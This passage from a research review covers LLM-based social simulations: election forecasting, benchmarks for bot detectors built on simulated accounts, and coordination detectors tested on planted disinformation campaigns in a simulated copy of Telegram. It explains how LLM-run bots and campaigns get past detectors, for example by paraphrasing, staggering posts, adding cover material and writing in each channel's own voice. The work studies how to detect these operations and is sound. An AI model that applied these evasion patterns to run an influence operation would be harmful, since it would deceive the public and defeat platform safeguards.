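Zhou and colleagues found similar disagreement in Georgia, which Trump won by about two points. They had six models simulate the same voters, with either a neutral briefing or one slanted against Harris. The table shows Trump's lead in percentage points, with negative numbers where Harris was ahead.

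| Model | Neutral briefing | Briefing slanted against Harris |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max, April 2024 | 10.0 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.8 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −4.7 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | −7.8 | −3.7 |
| Qwen-Max, September 2024 | −16.1 | −9.5 |

Only two of the six models put Trump ahead when given the neutral briefing. Two versions of Qwen-Max released five months apart differed by 26 points. Zhou and colleagues used the April version for their main simulation and acknowledge that this "fortuitous" choice was critical to the simulation's success.

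Harris's support in Pennsylvania also varied with the wording of the briefing, from 36.2 to 58.6 percent across eight versions. Zhou and colleagues describe the changes as minor rephrasing, but the versions also differed in how much detail they contained. Reversing the order of the candidates in the answer format changed some votes too. One simulated woman over 75 gave Harris a 50 percent chance of getting her vote when Trump was listed first, and gave Trump a 50 percent chance when Harris was listed first.

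In Kang's simulation of the 2017 presidential race, changing the description of the election raised the predicted vote share of Ahn Cheol-soo, a third-party candidate, from 0.9 to 18.8 percent and cut the average error from 13.3 to 5.1 points. A researcher can therefore keep the same simulated voters and still shift the result by more than most campaigns could shift a real one.

### Claims about swinging an election

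No published simulator seems to combine a population that matches a real election result with a manipulation campaign that spreads through that population's social network. Zhou and colleagues describe their voters as "atomistic" because the voters never talk to one another. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* may come closest. It replicates a Facebook turnout experiment with census-based voters on a real Twitter network, but it tests encouragement to vote rather than deception.

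Researchers could put a manipulator like Glenn into ElectionSim. The match with past results would support the simulation's starting point, but not the voters' response to him. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) argues more generally that agreement on totals does not show that individual agents behave for valid reasons. Suppose two simulated populations both give candidate A 51 percent, but voters in the first ignore everything they read online, while a tenth of voters in the second switch sides after reading a single false post. Both populations fit the official result equally well, even though a campaign of false posts would decide the election only in the second.

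Comparing results with a matched baseline cancels a model's constant lean towards one candidate, but not differences between models in how easily their simulated voters change their minds. In the Georgia test, the slanted briefing improved Trump's position by 4 points with GPT-4o and by 19 points with the April version of Qwen-Max. Whether the same propaganda changes the winner of a close simulated election could therefore depend on the model.

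To support a claim that bots could swing a real election, a simulator would have to reproduce measured changes in people's votes, such as those in experiments on AI persuasion of real voters. It would also need a realistic number of operators, because Storhampton's manipulator was one of only 20 agents when he seemed to have an effect.

Testbeds can still be useful without such data. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that researchers should use simulations mainly to explain social patterns and develop hypotheses, and less to replicate or predict events. The dilution effect is one such hypothesis, and researchers can test it by separately varying the number of manipulators and the number of accounts each voter follows.

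## Testing bot detectors on simulated accounts

Simulation may suit testing bot detectors better than studying elections, because a simulated bot stands in for other software, whereas a simulated voter stands in for a person. A bot detector is a program that judges whether a single account is automated. Researchers usually train it on accounts labelled "bot" or "human", then test it on other labelled accounts.

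### What detectors use and how researchers score them

Detectors draw on up to four kinds of information:

- the profile, such as the name, biography, creation date and number of followers;
- the posts, including signs that a language model wrote them;
- the timing and order of the account's actions;
- the network of accounts it follows, replies to or shares.

In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that uses everything on this list except the network. To capture the order of actions, they write each account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply. They then compress the string, as one would a computer file. A repetitive history such as ORPORPORP shrinks more than an irregular one, and this repetition can be a sign of automation. Detectors that use the network are often graph neural networks, models that classify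 an account partly by its neighbours.

A hit is a bot that the detector flags, a miss is a bot that it fails to flag, and a false alarm is a human account that it flags.

- Accuracy is the share of all accounts that the detector judges correctly.
- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms), the share of flagged accounts that are bots.
- Recall = hits / (hits + misses), the share of bots that the detector finds.
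- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of bots and wrongly flags 5 percent of human accounts. The table shows its results for three groups of 2,000 accounts.

| | 1,000 bots | 200 bots | 20 bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 900 | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.5% | 95.0% |
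| Precision | 94.7% | 66.7% | 15.4% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

The detector is equally good in all three columns, but when bots are rare, most of the accounts it flags belong to people. The accuracy figure does not reflect this and even rises slightly as bots become rarer. In the last column, a program that labeled every account human would find no bots but still be 99 percent accurate.

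F1 can be misleading too. If half the accounts are bots, a program that flags every account has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Two older detectors that Wang and colleagues tested did almost exactly this. They cite a 2017 estimate that 9 to 15 percent of active Twitter accounts behaved like bots, and the middle column is closest to that real-world share.

### Certain labels for the bots

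Real bots powered by language models are hard to collect. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), the paper on fox8, notes that several earlier studies of bots with machine-written text relied on the same 23 Twitter accounts, which had disclosed that they were automated. Labeling suspicious accounts by hand is also difficult. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a test in which crowd workers judged sophisticated spam bots correctly less than 24 percent of the time.

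The labels on simulated bots are certain, but the human accounts usually come from a real platform, so their labels can still be wrong. If one of these accounts is actually a bot and a detector flags it, the test counts the correct detection as a false positive.

### Early tests on accounts run by language models

The first results were fairly reassuring. Li, Yang and Zhao (2023), in *Are you in a Masquerade?*, studied Chirper, a website where people describe a character and a language model runs its account. They tested two existing detectors that rely on profiles and individual posts. One detector's F1 was 0.708, down from 0.757 on older bots, and the other's was 0.827, down from 0.855.

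Chirper's accounts did not need to pass as human, and they tended to talk about themselves. Their posts shared at least one keyword with the account's description 58 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for people and 33 percent for older bots. The human accounts came from Twitter, so differences between the two websites may also have helped the detectors.

Qiao and colleagues built a harder test from a year of posts and comments in six Reddit news forums, written by 1,907 accounts that they had checked and labelled as human. They added 1,000 bots run by GPT-4o-mini, with profiles, texts and activity modelled on those of real users. The bots had to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and American politics, and discuss other news in between.

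The software first turned this goal into a schedule of dated actions. For each action, a bot received posts from the forums, relevant news articles and its own earlier posts, and then wrote something or moved on. The resulting dataset, BotSim-24, contains the profiles, texts and replies of all 2,907 accounts.

Qiao and colleagues tested 11 existing detection methods on BotSim-24. They retrained each method on 70 percent of each dataset rather than simply applying detectors already trained on older bots. The table gives accuracy in percent for BotSim-24 and two sets of older Twitter accounts.

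| Information used | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and activity (4 methods) | 95.9–97.0 | 80.1–85.7 | 71.4–77.5 |
| Posts (1 method) | 96.2 | 71.3 | 50.8 |
| Profile and posts (1 method) | 95.1 | 85.1 | 67.6 |
| Network with other data (5 methods) | 97.5–98.6 | 77.2–86.9 | 72.7–89.9 |

About 66 percent of the accounts in BotSim-24 are human, so a program that always answered "human" would be more accurate than the method that uses only posts and nearly as accurate as the one that also uses profiles. Most methods therefore had trouble detecting these bots even after training on them.

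The best network methods did much better, partly because the human posts and comments were recordings, so no human in the dataset ever replies to a bot. Qiao and colleagues recognise that this artificial gap helps graph neural networks tell humans from bots. When they reversed some of the links to imitate humans replying to bots, two such detectors performed worse at first. Performance rose again as they reversed more links, perhaps because the changes created a new pattern to learn.

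They also asked language models to recognise the bots from their texts. GPT-4 Turbo was right 39 percent of the time without examples and 71 percent of the time with five. The examples may show the model how this simulator's bots write, since five can't teach it much about bots in general.

### A near-perfect detector

Wang and colleagues report far better results for TRACE-Bot. They tested it on BotSim-24 and on Fox8-23, which combines the 1,140 accounts of the real fox8 botnet with 1,140 human accounts.

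| | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.985 | 0.975 |
| Precision | 0.983 | 0.957 |
| Recall | 0.987 | 0.995 |
| F1 | 0.985 | 0.976 |
| Accuracy with profile data alone | 0.985 | 0.990 |

On Fox8-23, these figures correspond to three missed bots and four false alarms among 456 test accounts. By contrast, the detectors that researchers tried on fox8 in 2023 failed. But TRACE-Bot had an advantage, because it was trained on 60 percent of each dataset, including other accounts from the same botnet.

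As the last row of the table shows, profile data alone matched the full detector on Fox8-23 and slightly outperformed it on BotSim-24, so analyzing posts and activity did not improve accuracy. On BotSim-24, the order of actions alone gave an accuracy of 0.55.

Profiles may distinguish bots from humans for reasons unrelated to automation. The human accounts in Fox8-23 come from collections made several years before researchers found fox8, and TRACE-Bot's profile data include each account's creation date. If many of fox8's accounts were newer, the date alone could identify them as bots. In BotSim-24, the real Reddit users' profiles built up over time, while a language model helped generate the bots' profiles. Wang and colleagues did not test how much any single profile field contributed.

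The mix of bots and humans in the BotSim-24 test is also unclear. The paper says the test accounts kept the dataset's original proportions, but the reported scores fit a test with equal numbers of each. A table in the paper swaps the two totals, listing 1,906 bots and 1,000 humans.

Comparisons between detectors depend heavily on how researchers set up each one. Qiao and colleagues found that BotRGCN, a graph neural network, was 89.9 percent accurate on BotSim-24. Wang and colleagues tried three versions of it on the same dataset, and the best was 69.2 percent accurate. Some of TRACE-Bot's lead over older methods may therefore come from testing weak versions of those methods.

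### Moving a detector to another simulator

In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a harder test, in which they trained ten detectors on TwiBot-22, a set of one million Twitter accounts, and tested them on bots from four simulators: OASIS, BotSim, EvoBot and their own GraphMind. Some researchers, including the EvoBot and GraphMind teams, train simulated bots to avoid detection so that others can test detectors on bots that are harder to detect.

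Bu and colleagues ran 1,000 OASIS agents for 50 rounds and added 1,000 human accounts. The GraphMind dataset also combines 1,000 bots with 1,000 human accounts from TwiBot-20. The table groups the results, given as percentages, by what the detectors use.

| Test accounts | Accuracy, profile (4) | Accuracy, posts (1) | Accuracy, network (5) | F1, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-22 | 67–78 | 70 | 74–82 | 32–58 |
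| OASIS | 67–73 | 68 | 71–86 | 45–81 |
| EvoBot | 69–76 | 59 | 76–89 | 55–83 |
| BotSim-24 | 71–78 | 51 | 73–90 | 50–87 |
| GraphMind, smaller model | 69–74 | 51 | 62–77 | 45–71 |
| GraphMind, larger model | 66–71 | 47 | 60–76 | 46–69 |

Bu and colleagues conclude that existing detectors have fundamental weaknesses. The detectors' scores on GraphMind are low. Half of GraphMind's accounts are bots, so a program that flagged every account would have an F1 of 67 percent, close to the best detector's score. The detector that reads only posts did no better than chance.

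However, the table is weak evidence about moving detectors between simulators. All 20 BotSim-24 figures behind that row are identical to those Qiao and colleagues had published for detectors trained on BotSim-24 itself. For the four profile-based detectors, seven of the eight scores on EvoBot also exactly match those on GraphMind's smaller model. Two different sets of bots are unlikely to produce the same scores, so this may be a copying error. OASIS and GraphMind are therefore the more credible tests of transfer, if the detectors learned only from TwiBot-22 as described.

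The detectors also did poorly on TwiBot-22. Only 14 percent of its accounts are bots, so a program that labeled every account human would be right 86 percent of the time if the test accounts had the same mix. None of the ten detectors was that accurate. Qiao and colleagues attribute similar results in their own tests to the dataset's unreliable labels. A detector that has learned little from its training data may fail on new bots even if they are no more sophisticated than the ones it was trained on.

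Even so, a detector can score almost perfectly on one simulator and fail on another, because it may learn patterns specific to the simulator it was trained on. The instructions for BotSim's agents, for instance, include a sample profile with the biography "Stay informed, stay curious." If many bots imitate it, a detector can find them by looking for short, cheerful mottos. It would then do badly on a simulator that leaves biographies blank.

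Bu and colleagues found that fewer than 2 percent of pairs of accounts in the OASIS, EvoBot and BotSim networks were connected by any chain of links. In a Facebook study they cite, about 92 percent of pairs were within five steps of each other. A graph neural network can score well on such simulators by flagging isolated accounts, but a real bot that follows a few popular users would not be isolated.

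Researchers could find out how much TRACE-Bot depends on such habits by training it on BotSim-24 and testing it on Fox8-23, then doing the reverse. Wang and colleagues report neither test, but they acknowledge that their detector may adapt poorly to other platforms and that they have not thoroughly tested it on older kinds of bots.

### Generated bots compared with real accounts

A detector can miss simulated bots that differ clearly from people if it looks for other signs. Ng and Carley (2025), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, had GPT-4.1-mini write posts for 45,745 generated accounts that argued about an invented song contest. They compared the posts with averages from an earlier study of about 200 million users of X. The table gives some of their measurements per post.

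| | Generated bots | Real bots | Real humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words such as "I" and "my" | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Mentions of other users | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Abusive words | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Negative words | 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Positive words | 0.003 | 2.88 | 3.10 |

On every measure in the table, real bots are closer to real humans than the generated bots are to either group. A detector trained on these generated accounts could do well on them by counting hashtags or looking for posts without emotion, but it would then find few real bots.

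An existing detector, Tiny-BotBuster, gave the generated accounts an average bot score of only 0.36, where 1 means certainly a bot. The standard deviation was 0.43, close to the maximum possible for that average, so most scores must have been near 0 or near 1. The detector apparently scored roughly a third of the accounts as obvious bots and most of the rest as human.

Some of the differences come from the set-up. The prompt told the model to include hashtags, and people discuss a song contest in different language from the politics and daily life they post about on X. Fans and critics of a singer should still use some emotional words, so the values near zero are surprising. Ng and Carley attribute the lack of abusive language to the model's safeguards. When they changed the prompt, several measures moved closer to those of real accounts, though most still did not match them. The gap is therefore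 specific to this model and these prompts, and another simulator could produce a different one.

The network also had artificial features. Its star-shaped clusters looked like those around a real bot, but the numerical measures did not match. The rule for choosing whom to contact gave the generated accounts the same average for incoming, outgoing and total connections, whereas these averages differ among real users.

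### What a score says about real bots

A detector that scores well on simulated bots can separate those bots from the human accounts in the test. The score is evidence about real bots only if they share the features that the detector relies on. TRACE-Bot's result on Fox8-23 is more relevant because the bots were real, but they all belonged to a single network whose operators exposed it through carelessness.

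A low score can be more informative than a high one, because if a cheap model produces accounts that a detector misses, a real operator could probably produce similar ones. But the test covers only the information in the dataset. Platforms have additional records, such as how and from where someone logs in, and Meta says its automated systems removed most of IntelEye's accounts.

Tests would be more useful if researchers trained a detector on several simulators and tested it on one it had not seen, with human accounts from the same platform and period. They would also need to report the rate of false alarms, which matter more when bots are rare than in a test with equal numbers of bots and humans. On Fox8-23, TRACE-Bot wrongly flagged about 1.8 percent of human accounts. With the same error rates on a platform where one account in a hundred is a bot, only about 36 percent of flagged accounts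 would be bots. If bots were as rare as the fake accounts that Appel and colleagues studied on Facebook, about one for every 61,000 users, the detector would wrongly flag roughly a thousand people for every bot it caught.

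## Testing coordination detectors on campaigns with known members

A bot detector classifies accounts one at a time, so it can miss a campaign whose accounts all look ordinary. A coordination detector looks for groups of accounts whose behaviour is unexpectedly similar. For TeleTwin, Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested five kinds of coordination detector on the campaigns they had planted in stored Telegram messages, then repeated the test in a simulation of the same channels. The detector that did best on the real messages was little better than guessing in the simulation.

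### From single accounts to groups

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes 23 Twitter accounts that took the same name, one after another, within five days in 2017. A single account may have a good reason to change its name, but 23 accounts are unlikely to choose the same one by coincidence. Coordinated accounts need not be bots. In two of the three cases where Pacheco and colleagues could check, a bot detector gave most of the coordinated accounts low, human-like scores.

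Many later detectors follow their method, which has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour that independent users would seldom share, such as posting the same links.
2. Connect each account to the items it posted, giving less weight to items that are popular with everyone.
3. Connect accounts to one another, with stronger ties where their items overlap more.
4. Remove the weak ties and look for clusters among the accounts that remain.

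The resulting network differs from a follow network. Two accounts can be connected in it without ever having interacted, according to the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024).

Detectors commonly use these signals:

- identical text, when accounts post the same words;
- shared links, when they post the same web address within a short time;
- synchrony, when they post at the same moments more often than their activity levels would predict;
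- similar wording, when their posts have many words and phrases in common;
- similar meaning, when their posts make nearly the same point, even if the words or languages differ.

Real campaigns have left several of these traces. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes accounts that promoted the same web page and posted within five minutes of one another. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) used shared links to find groups promoting Russian-affiliated media on both Telegram and X before the 2024 American election.

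An operator can easily avoid some of these signals. In 2020 Pacheco and colleagues warned that campaigns could use a language model such as GPT-2 to paraphrase their messages, but expected the hashtags to stay the same.

### What archived campaigns can show

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) tested five signals on operations from Twitter's archive of removed accounts, grouping the operations by country of origin. It compared the removed accounts with ordinary users who had posted the same hashtags.

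Results are reported as AUC, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen campaign account higher than a randomly chosen ordinary account. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Signal | AUC with settings from earlier work | AUC with the best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Same links | 0.61 | 0.72 |
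| Same re-shared tweets | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Rapid re-sharing of the same accounts | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Similar meaning | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The right-hand column is optimistic because finding the best settings requires knowing who the members are. Combining all five signals and ranking accounts by their centrality in the combined network raised the AUC to 0.84.

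Small groups are harder to find. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, calculate for each pair of accounts the probability p that two independent users would act on the same items so close together in time. They convert it into a score:

Y = −ln(p) − 1

The score averages 0 for independent accounts. Let μ be its average among the pairs in a campaign of k accounts on a platform with n accounts. For small campaigns, a standard fast method detects the group only if

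μ > √n / (k − 1)

With 10,000 accounts on the platform, a campaign of 101 needs an average score of 1 to be detected, or a typical p of about 1 in 7. A campaign of 11 needs an average score of 10, or a typical p of about 1 in 60,000. The members of a small campaign must therefore behave far more alike for this method to detect them.

Iannucci and colleagues searched the traces of 26 labelled operations and found unusually dense clusters almost everywhere, but many of these clusters were not part of the operation. When they combined seven kinds of action, typically only 4 to 22 percent of the accounts their method picked belonged to the campaign, depending on how they defined chance.

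Dense clusters have many innocent causes. Share buttons on news sites produce identical messages, and supporters of a cause use the same hashtags. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports false alarms when users reacted to real-world events. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), researchers have had only limited success in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination.

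The archive may also make detectors look better than they are. Iannucci and colleagues found the campaigns most easily by ignoring users' daily rhythms, which suggests that these operators made little effort to post at natural times. Operators who did make that effort may have escaped the platform's detection and never entered the archive. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) adds that each archive records a particular operation and period, whereas operators adapt. Researchers who plant a campaign can instead vary what its operators try to hide.

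### A simulated copy of Telegram

Antonakaki and Ioannidis call their simulation a digital twin, meaning a simulated copy of a particular real system. Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's posts, so each agent plays a channel instead of a person. They built the twin from their collection of messages posted in 195 channels from March to August 2025. About a fifth of the messages concern Gaza or Iran.

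The twin contains 120 of these channels. Twenty belong to governments or state media, and the software replays their real messages at the original times, which brings news into the simulation. Agents running the open model Qwen2.5-72B operate the other 100. Each agent receives its channel's title, description and eight real posts as style examples. In each session it reads up to 12 recent messages, then writes posts or forwards messages.

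Past behaviour determines how active each channel is. The expected number of messages in an hour is

λ = r × a × h

where r is the channel's number of messages per active day, a is the share of days on which it was active, and h is the share of its messages that fall in that hour of the day. A channel that posts 40 messages per active day, is active on 90 percent of days and sends 5 percent of its messages between eight and nine in the morning would be expected to send 40 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 1.8 messages in that hour.

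The researchers first tried to control forwarding through the prompt. With small changes in wording, the share of forwarded messages ranged from 2 to 24 percent, compared with about 10 percent on the real channels. They therefore let the software set the number of forwards and the model choose which messages to forward.

### How closely the twin followed a war

Antonakaki and Ioannidis built the agents using messages from March to May and tested them on messages from June to August. The test period includes the war between Iran and Israel, which began on 13 June 2025. None of the prompts mentioned the war, and the model dates from 2024, so the agents could learn about it only from the replayed messages and one another's posts.

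The researchers compared the twin with a reactive baseline, a simple program without a language model. The baseline posts more when the state channels do, but it reuses texts from March to May.

| | Twin | Reactive baseline | Real channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real daily number of messages on Gaza and Iran | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Such messages on 13 June, relative to the week before | 2.2 times | 1.4 times | 10.6 times |
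| Share of all messages about Gaza or Iran | 52% | 22% | 27% |
| Forwarded messages that at least four channels forwarded | 3.2% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Most channels forwarding one message | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| AUC for telling its posts from real ones | 0.96 | 0.65 | |

The twin followed the daily rise and fall of attention much better than the baseline, but it greatly underestimated the rise on the first day of the war. A high correlation doesn't require the response to be the right size. The rise was too small partly because the twin's agents wrote too much about the conflict on ordinary days, which left less room for an increase. Matching each agent's style examples to its channel's usual mix of topics raised the first-day peak from 2.2 to 3.0 times the normal level.

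The reactive baseline is also a weak comparison because it can copy an increase in the number of messages from state channels but not a change in their subject. A program that also copied the share of state messages about Gaza and Iran might have followed the war well without a language model.

Forwarding chains grew too large because the agents tended to pick the same messages. Real channels habitually forward from particular sources, and the twin reproduced this pattern poorly. Only 22 percent of its forwarding links overlapped with real ones, compared with 43 percent for the baseline.

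The last row of the table comes from a classifier that uses short sequences of letters. It separated the twin's simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96, meaning that, given one of each, it would rank them correctly 96 percent of the time. The baseline's posts are real but several months old, and the classifier separated them from newer posts with an AUC of 0.65, so changes in the news explain only part of the twin's score.

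### Planted campaigns among real messages

To test detectors, Antonakaki and Ioannidis added campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to the real messages. Each campaign channel imitated the style of a real channel and, as cover, published ten ordinary posts a day about current news. In most campaigns, each channel also published four posts a day promoting an invented story, such as a fictitious relief group diverting aid convoys. Some campaigns used vaguer rumours with no distinctive names.

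The researchers created 20 kinds of campaign, each in three versions. The table gives the average AUC for some of them. Unless otherwise noted, each campaign had ten channels, a story with distinctive names, and no links.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
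| Paraphrases, posted within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| The same, without a link, five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| English and Russian, spread over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Vague rumour, paraphrased, once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
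| Vague rumour in each channel's own voice, once a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Each of the first three detectors worked only when its cue was present. The AUC of 0.41 was worse than guessing because ordinary channels sometimes repeat one another's text, while a paraphrasing campaign seldom does. The wording detector was less accurate with small campaigns and vague rumours. The meaning detector ranked the campaigns with four promotional posts a day almost perfectly, including those in two languages.

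The quiet campaigns were hard to find despite an AUC of 0.94. With up to 195 ordinary channels in the test, about 12 of them would score higher than a typical campaign channel, enough to fill the top ten. The ten highest-scoring channels included on average only one campaign channel when the rumour was paraphrased, and 0.3 when each channel told it in its own voice.

The detector's formula helps explain the drop. For channels i and j, the strength of the tie is

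w = c / √(nᵢ × nⱼ)

where c is the number of matching pairs of messages and nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of original posts by each channel. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Dividing by the number of posts stops busy news channels from scoring highly just because they cover the same events.

Suppose each promotional post matches exactly one post from each other campaign channel, and the cover posts match nothing. In one week, a channel with four promotional posts a day has 28 of them among 98 posts. Each tie is 28 / 98 = 0.29, and five ties add up to a score of 1.43. With one promotional post a day, each tie is 7 / 77 = 0.09, and the score is 0.45. Real channels in the twin's sample had a median score of 0.14, and a tenth of them scored above 0.44. A campaign channel with four promotional posts a day therefore scores well above the real channels, but with one a day it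 scores about the same as the real channels near the top tenth.

The campaign's cover posts may have made it easier to detect. One model wrote all of them in response to the same day's headlines, so they probably resembled one another more than real posts would. A control group of channels with cover posts but no invented story would make it possible to measure this effect, but none of the 20 campaigns included one. This similarity can't explain the whole result, because the quiet campaigns used the same kind of cover posts and didn't reach the top of the list.

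Tweets with similar meaning were the weakest signal of coordination in Luceri and colleagues' tests on real Twitter campaigns, with an AUC of 0.52 at best. Their method connected accounts after a single pair of similar tweets, whereas TeleTwin's detector counts the matches and adjusts for activity. TeleTwin's planted campaigns were also much more uniform than many real ones, because every channel promoted the same claim on the same schedule. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) warns that the coordination such methods assume may not exist in practice. A near-perfect result on TeleTwin's loud campaigns therefore doesn't mean the detector would find a campaign whose accounts divide up subjects and roles.

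### False alarms across political groups

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also set each detector to catch 80 percent of the campaign channels and counted the real channels it wrongly flagged. For loud campaigns, the meaning detector flagged at most 0.3 percent of real channels. For the quiet campaign in which channels used their own voices, it flagged 16.6 percent, or about 32 of 195, to catch eight campaign channels.

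These errors were unevenly distributed:

| Group of real channels | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Iranian-aligned | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

The researchers attribute the pattern to similarities between channels in the same group. For instance, aggregators pass on the same agency reports, and state-aligned outlets echo one another. The detector doesn't take a channel's politics as an input, but a platform that acted on its results would still remove far more channels from some political groups than from others.

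A different detector can disadvantage a different group. During the war, the wording detector flagged 62.5 percent of the Israeli channels but only 8 percent of the Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so each one shifts that percentage by 12.5 points. These figures show that errors can be very uneven across groups, but they are too rough to predict which groups a detector would disadvantage elsewhere.

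### The same test inside the twin

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran ten-channel campaigns for a week inside the twin, where the other channels could read, forward or restate the campaign's posts. They ran each of three set-ups twice.

All the detectors failed. The meaning detector had perfectly ranked a paraphrasing campaign of the same kind among real messages, but its AUC fell to 0.61 and 0.58 in the two runs. To catch eight of the ten campaign channels, it wrongly flagged between 62 and 72 of the 120 other channels across the three set-ups.

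Part of the reason is that the campaign channels posted more cover material. They now matched the posting rate of the real channels they imitated, averaging 45.5 ordinary posts a day instead of ten. Promotional posts made up 28 of each channel's roughly 347 posts over a week. Under the same simple assumptions as before, each tie is 28 / 347 = 0.08, and five ties add up to about 0.4. That would still be well above the median of 0.14 among real channels.

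Inside the twin, however, the simulated channels had a median score of 6.1 even without a campaign, about 40 times the median for the real channels. That is about 1.2 per tie, which can exceed 1 because one message can match several others. At that rate, two channels with 347 posts each would have about 420 matching pairs, 15 times the campaign's 28. The same model wrote every simulated channel's posts in response to the same news, so the whole population already looked coordinated by this detector's measure.

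The same model generated the campaign channels' cover posts, so these also matched other channels' posts. The invented story added only about 0.4 to a typical score of around 6, which is consistent with an AUC slightly above 0.5.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis changed both the amount of cover and the background, so their results don't show exactly how much each contributed, but the formula gives a rough estimate. A score of 0.4 is close to the quiet campaigns' score, and the detector ranked those campaigns with an AUC of about 0.9 among real messages. The extra cover could therefore have made the campaign hard to pick out, but most of the further drop to about 0.6 probably came from the homogeneous background. Planting a campaign with 45.5 cover posts a day among the real messages would test this.

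This kind of error can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate a detector. In BotSim, the bots were easier to find because humans didn't reply to them, whereas TeleTwin's channels were so uniform that they hid the campaign. Researchers would find the second problem if they measured how similar the ordinary accounts are before adding a campaign.

The evidence comes from a preprint, and the 40-fold difference may be specific to its setup. One language model simulated all the channels and wrote the campaigns, and the agents had no memory beyond their examples and recent feed. The comparison with the war relies on a single three-month run. Several models, or agents with longer histories, might produce a more varied population.

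### Narrative laundering

In two of the set-ups inside the twin, each campaign channel appeared in the feeds of five ordinary simulated channels. The ordinary channels rarely forwarded the campaign channel's posts, but they often restated the story as their own. Antonakaki and Ioannidis call this narrative laundering, because the new post no longer shows where the story came from. IO Factory uses "laundering" for operators relaying campaign material, whereas here ordinary channels restate the story unprompted.

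In both runs with the paraphrasing campaign, 15 ordinary channels restated the campaign's story, in 46 posts in one run and 31 in the other. They forwarded the campaign's own posts only two to five times. When ordinary channels could not see the campaign, none restated its story, so exposure very probably caused the restatements.

The second campaign spread a vague rumour in each channel's own voice. Ten channels restated it in 50 posts in the first run, and twelve restated it in 24 posts in the second, without forwarding any of the originals. The researchers didn't run this campaign with its posts hidden from ordinary channels, so some of the restatements could be coincidental. A channel that covers Gaza may well write about a new humanitarian corridor without having read the rumour.

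Antonakaki and Ioannidis argue that channels influenced by a campaign are among those most likely to be mistaken for its members. This is plausible because both groups publish the same story, but the results support it only weakly. In the paraphrasing runs, the meaning detector flagged 11 of the 15 channels that had restated the story, but also about half of the others.

Comparing texts is not enough to tell a campaign's members from its audience. The twin's log records which channel published the story first and who had seen it before repeating it. On a real platform, outside researchers rarely know what each account has seen, so they would have to rely on posting times, account histories and changes in who forwards whom.

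## How closely simulated users match real ones in opinion, language and behaviour

TeleTwin's simulated channels wrote so much alike that the detectors could no longer pick out the campaign. This is a problem of fidelity, or how closely a simulation reproduces measured human behaviour. Researchers test fidelity by comparing simulated users' opinions, language and behaviour with data from real people. A simulated population can match real people well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

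### Opinions

The oldest tests use surveys. A researcher describes a respondent to the model by traits such as age, sex and party, asks it a survey question, and repeats this for many respondents. Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2023) and called the results "silicon samples". According to the summary of this and related work in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2025), models came close to the real distribution of opinions in the United States but did worse with populations that do not speak English.

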